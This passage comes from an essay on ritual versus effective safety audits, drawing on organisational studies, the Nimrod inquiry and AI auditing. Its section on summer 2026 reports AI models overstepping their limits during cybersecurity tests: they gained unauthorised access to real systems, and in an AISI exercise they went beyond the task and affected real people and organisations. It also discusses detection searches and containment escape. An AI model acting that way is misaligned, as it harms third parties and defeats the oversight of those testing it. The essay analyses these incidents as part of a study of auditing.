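To avoid box-ticking, Brundage and colleagues propose audits that cover the whole organisation, including its security, its safety decisions and the models that only its own staff use. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic employees were heavily using a model more capable than any the company had released, which an audit limited to public products would have missed. They also propose standards that keep up with the industry, and auditors who can apply judgement in cases the standards don't cover.

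The scale could still become another box to tick. A developer might advertise a "Level 2 audit", and customers might take this to mean its models are fairly safe. Regulators could reduce the confusion by requiring developers to publish the auditor's conclusion next to the level.

Money is another constraint. According to The Decoder, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted. Its backers include employees of AI companies, who may want their employers held to account, and an AI insurance business, which would benefit from accurate audits because it loses money when it misjudges a risk.

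### When AI agents left their test environments

Power predicted that scandals produce more auditing, and testing failures in the summer of 2026 offered a new chance to check this. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet.

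Five days later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed an incident in one of its own hacking exercises, for which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. METR investigated a separate intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

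These tests themselves caused the harm, whereas reviewers normally look for dangers that someone else has created. One of the testers was a government institute.

More auditing followed, as Power would have expected. By the end of August, Anthropic was planning an independent review with METR. In September it promised stronger outside assessment and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. METR's president gave written testimony to the US Senate the same month, and the embedded teams started in the autumn. Some of this growth began before the first disclosure. METR announced in mid-August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, and most of that period came before the disclosure.

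The incidents also led to fixes. The institute stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also described changes the company had made. The company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The critics' case would be much stronger if the extra auditing had replaced these measures.

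The best evidence for the defenders came from preparing for a review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed some tests with internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, before METR had commented on it. The missed tests included a fourth incident, from January. Like the BlackBerry QNX engineers who were asked to argue against their own product, Anthropic's staff found something new because they were doing a different task.

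Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million to Claude for closer inspection. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but less so than the number of transcripts suggests. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still have about a 5% chance (0.47⁴) of finding all four, so this one could have missed about half of any others. The four also came from tests built by the same partner, so the search might do worse on incidents of another kind.

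The European Commission has powers that METR lacks. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the same outlet, the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI by mid-October how they test and contain their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers these tests.

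If the Commission goes ahead, it could ask for the companies' written containment procedures and check that they are complete, which would be control of control. It could also have its own experts test whether an agent can escape containment.

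## Whether empty reviews stay empty and whether reassurance does harm

Gujarat's factories had been filing pollution audits for thirteen years when the reform experiment began, and by then a clean report was very weak evidence that a factory met the pollution limits. A defender of weak review can say that the reformers only had to change the incentives, because trained auditors, a legal duty on factories to submit audits and a regulator receiving the reports were already in place. A critic can ask how much the factories discharged in those years while their audits showed them within the limits. Neither can compare Gujarat with what would have happened there without audits, so the case for or against weak review depends on whether empty reviews tend to improve and whether people take less care because of them.

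### When staff start to mean it

András Tilcsik (2010), in *From Ritual to Reality*, followed a government agency in a post-Communist country that had adopted a formal budgeting procedure for show. The agency produced the documents but kept making its real decisions the old way. To do the paperwork, it had to hire people who understood it, and these newcomers believed in the procedure, unlike the officials who had adopted it. As they gained numbers and influence over the years, the agency began to budget the way its documents described. Tilcsik attributes this change to who worked there and what they believed.

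Empty procedures may not stay empty. Meyer and Rowan described organisations that keep their rules separate from their work, but somebody has to administer the rules, and people who take that job seriously may not want to keep the two separate. An AI developer that published risk reports only to look responsible would still need staff to write them, and some of those staff would probably care about the risks.

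One agency can't show how often this happens, and agencies where the ritual carried on unchanged may be less likely to be studied because they are less interesting. The mechanism could also fail if a company hired people for their skill at presentation or paid a contractor to write the documents, since nobody inside would learn anything. It may also take years to work, which is a long time in AI, although a reporting procedure can outlast many models.

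A ritual can also do harm when people start to follow it in earnest. In a study of an aid organisation in Sri Lanka, an accounting procedure that began as a ritual became real practice and drew work away from the organisation's mission. This closed the gap between policy and practice, but a procedure that does little for the goal diverts more work when everyone follows it.

So the hopeful reading of Tilcsik also assumes that the procedure would be useful if people followed it. That is plausible if a developer promises to run dangerous-capability tests and doesn't, but much less plausible if the tests cannot detect the danger, because staff who were more conscientious would just run more of them.

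### What closes the other gap

A procedure can be followed faithfully for years and remain ineffective. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* gives the example of Nestlé, which made substantial efforts, including local training, to monitor and remedy child labour among its cocoa suppliers. Many years later, these efforts had still not substantially reduced child labour on the farms.

The study compares four large multinationals under pseudonyms: two mining companies, a water utility and a tobacco company. The researchers conducted 81 interviews and read 70 reports, articles and web pages. For 13 social or environmental projects, they could judge whether a practice had achieved its purpose by asking whether managers and the intended beneficiaries thought it had. In three cases the managers thought the practice had succeeded but the beneficiaries disagreed, and the researchers sided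 with the beneficiaries.

One mining company and the water utility mostly achieved what they intended. Their local managers found out what was happening in particular communities and adapted the projects to it. The other two companies gathered information centrally and used it to make practices consistent everywhere, with little regard for their effects. When asked how such work started, 13 of 44 interviewees at the successful companies singled out lower-level managers, compared with one of 36 at the others.

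The companies also differed in their reasons for pursuing social responsibility. At the two less successful ones, 17 of 36 interviewees volunteered that it reduced risks to the company, and none said that it raised profits. At the other two, four of 45 mentioned risk and 12 mentioned profit. This fits Power's worry about organisations that manage their own exposure to blame, though success could instead have shaped the reasons people gave, since managers whose projects work have more reason to be confident about them.

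I would not put much weight on 13 projects at four companies, especially as a contact at each company helped to arrange the interviews.

 

Thirteen projects are still enough to show that a gap between means and ends is not inevitable, and the two mining companies are fairly similar.

The lesson only partly applies to AI. The successful companies could check directly whether a village was better off. A developer can likewise check whether its monitor catches staged attacks, but it can't run the same check with catastrophes. The study also found that outsiders have more trouble evaluating a company that keeps adapting its methods. A developer that designs new tests for each model may be doing better work than one that repeats a standard set, but its reports will be harder to compare.

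### Activity that cannot reveal danger

A caretaker might test a fire alarm every week by pressing a button that rings the bell. After 52 successful tests, the tenants would feel sure the alarm would warn them of a fire. But the button tests only the bell, so the caretaker would have recorded the same 52 successes if the smoke sensor had been dead all year.

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, call this "probative blindness", meaning that a safety activity gives people assurance it cannot justify. The definition is close to that of a ritual review, but it covers any safety activity, including those that end without a verdict. It can happen without anyone being cynical or lazy, as with the caretaker, who never missed a week.

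Rae and Alexander find the phenomenon both in past accidents and in everyday safety work. The accidents show that it happens, but not how often. In another paper, *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, they point out that using experts, combining several opinions and eliciting those opinions with a formal technique each raise confidence in a safety analysis. They ask when such judgements are valid. An AI developer that convened ten experts to estimate the chance of a catastrophe would face the same question, because the tenth opinion would add very little if all ten experts relied on the same tests.

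*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) explains why organisations keep up activities like these. It distinguishes "safety work", which is what people do to manage safety, such as writing risk assessments, from the "safety of work", which is the prevention of injury. Organisations find it very hard to show that they have prevented injuries, so they show that they are doing safety work instead. Rae and Provan argue that safety work is primarily a performance, though it may also prevent injuries.

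They do not conclude that organisations should drop safety work that prevents no injuries. An organisation that did no safety work could not convince others that it was doing enough, and so could not carry on its main business. This defends safety work from the organisation's point of view, but whether the public benefits depends on the business. If an empty review lets a hospital stay open, patients may be better off. If it lets a developer release a dangerous model that would otherwise have been held back, the review has done harm even if nobody became less careful.

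In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) studied the daily work of safety staff. The staff concentrated on administrative work, demonstrating safety to others, and social work. *Smoke Screen Safety*, a blog post critical of this classification of safety work, describes social work as affirming that safety is valued and achieved. Physical safety work, which changes the workplace itself, was harder for the staff to do within their organisations. They often could not state an objective for their tasks, and line managers' aims took priority over their advice.

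This doesn't prove that paperwork crowds out real protection, because managers might have blocked the physical changes anyway. In that case, cutting the paperwork would only have left the safety staff with less to do. To show displacement, somebody would have to reduce the paperwork at some sites and see whether the staff there fixed more hazards.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review*, the official inquiry (Haddon-Cave, 2009), reports that BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry's findings as reported in *Normalisation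 of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the Nimrod safety case left 40% of the risks open or without proper mitigation, including the fatal one. Nobody from the aircraft's home base had helped write it, and very few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

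Haddon-Cave thought safety cases of this kind had become "positively dangerous" because they lulled people into a false sense of security. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), he said people had assumed they could relax once they had outsourced the safety case to the manufacturer. His judgement deserves respect because he spent two years on the inquiry, but it does not measure how much care anyone would have taken without the document.

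Some of his own evidence counts against this. The people who wrote the safety case already assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's finding that this assumption turned the work into a box-ticking exercise. So existing complacency produced the empty review. The document can hardly have made the ground crews careless if they had never heard of it, though it may have reassured the officials above them. The aircraft had flown for decades without a safety case and would probably have kept flying without one.

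The inquiry concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident, so the clearest loss was the chance to find the fault. This finding shows that the weak review was much worse than a good one would have been, but it doesn't show whether it was worse than no review.

Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable and recommended that the ministry keep them but write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also recommended renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. Writing them in-house could also allow Tilcsik's mechanism to work, because the organisation then employs people who understand the argument. It does not make the review independent, so someone other than the writers still has to challenge the case.

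### How much lost care would cancel the benefit

Suppose that a review catches a fraction *d* of the dangerous faults in a system, and that people who trust the review relax, so the number of faults reaching it rises by a fraction *s*. The number of faults left, compared with no review, is

(1 − *d*)(1 + *s*)

The review does net harm when this is greater than 1, which happens when *s* is greater than *d*/(1 − *d*). A review that catches half of all faults does net harm only if relaxed precautions more than double the number of faults. For a review that catches 10%, an increase of just over 11% is enough, and for one that catches nothing, any increase is.

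The size of *s* therefore matters most for weak reviews, and it is the quantity about which least is known here. Haddon-Cave offers one piece of evidence from traffic engineering. The Dutch engineer Hans Monderman found that accidents fell after confusing signs were removed from some streets, and he explained this by drivers and pedestrians taking more care. But a driver can see a hazard and slow down, while an engineer who distrusts a safety review may not be able to see directly what is wrong with an AI model.

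Better evidence of harm comes from JPMorgan, where the approval of a faulty value-at-risk model let traders avoid reducing their positions. Reassurance may have had little to do with it, because a bad approval can remove an obstacle like the traders' risk limit even if everyone involved remains anxious.

The danger of a weak review thus depends heavily on what a pass allows. METR's May 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6 came after the model's release, so it could not have permitted that release. If governments required a reviewer's approval before release, a weak reviewer could do much more damage. Having no reviewer could also do much more damage if the law then allowed every release. Critics tend to compare an empty review with a ban, while defenders tend to compare it with a release that nobody examined, and each comparison is fair under some laws.

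### What a weak review displaces and what it leaves behind

A weak review that does harm this year might still be worth having if it brings a strong one sooner. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year with no review, 1.1% with a weak one, because people relax, and 0.5% with a strong one. If nobody starts with a weak review, the strong one arrives after ten years. The yearly chances then add up to 11% over twelve years, which slightly overstates the total chance.

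If the weak review develops into a strong one after six years, the total falls to 9.6%. If it satisfies everyone and the strong review does not arrive within the twelve years, the total rises to 13.2%. With these invented numbers, the weak review is justified only if it brings the strong one forward by at least about a year and eight months.

There is evidence that weak reviews leave behind useful skills and records. Gujarat's auditors kept their skills through years of bad incentives. Researchers could expose the weaknesses of New York's hiring audits because the law made employers publish summaries, and they could criticise the DNA laboratories because the validation reports were public. Reformers would have had nothing to work with if these reviews had been secret.

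The evidence on access is more ambiguous. METR's earlier reviews may have built the trust that led Anthropic to widen METR's access and give up the veto over publication. But the escapes of AI agents in the summer of 2026 gave Anthropic another reason to invite scrutiny, and it is impossible to tell from one company's agreements how much each contributed.

On the other side, the Sri Lankan study is evidence that a procedure can displace an organisation's proper work, and the bank surveys suggest that unimportant reviews use up validators' time. It is still conjecture that weak AI reviews do the same. But reviewers have other work to do, and a regulator that required a long report on every minor model could leave nobody free to look for gaps in developers' monitoring.

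Workplace safety regulators face a similar choice. In Comcare's *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*, a session for Australian inspectors, Provan and Rae asked what evidence inspectors rely on when they regulate management systems in the hope of protecting frontline workers. In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020) argue that safety science is stagnating for lack of empirical progress, and they want researchers to study work as people actually do it rather than concentrate on accidents. For AI, that could mean observing what a developer's engineers stop checking after an outside reviewer approves their system.

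The claim that weak review delays regulation is also conjecture. Legislators might leave an industry alone because reviewers seem to have its risks under control, or they might be embarrassed by a feeble review and pass something stronger. Researchers could compare how soon places with a weak audit law and places with none adopted a strong one. They would have to adjust for how worried each government already was, since those that passed a weak law were probably more worried than those that didn't.
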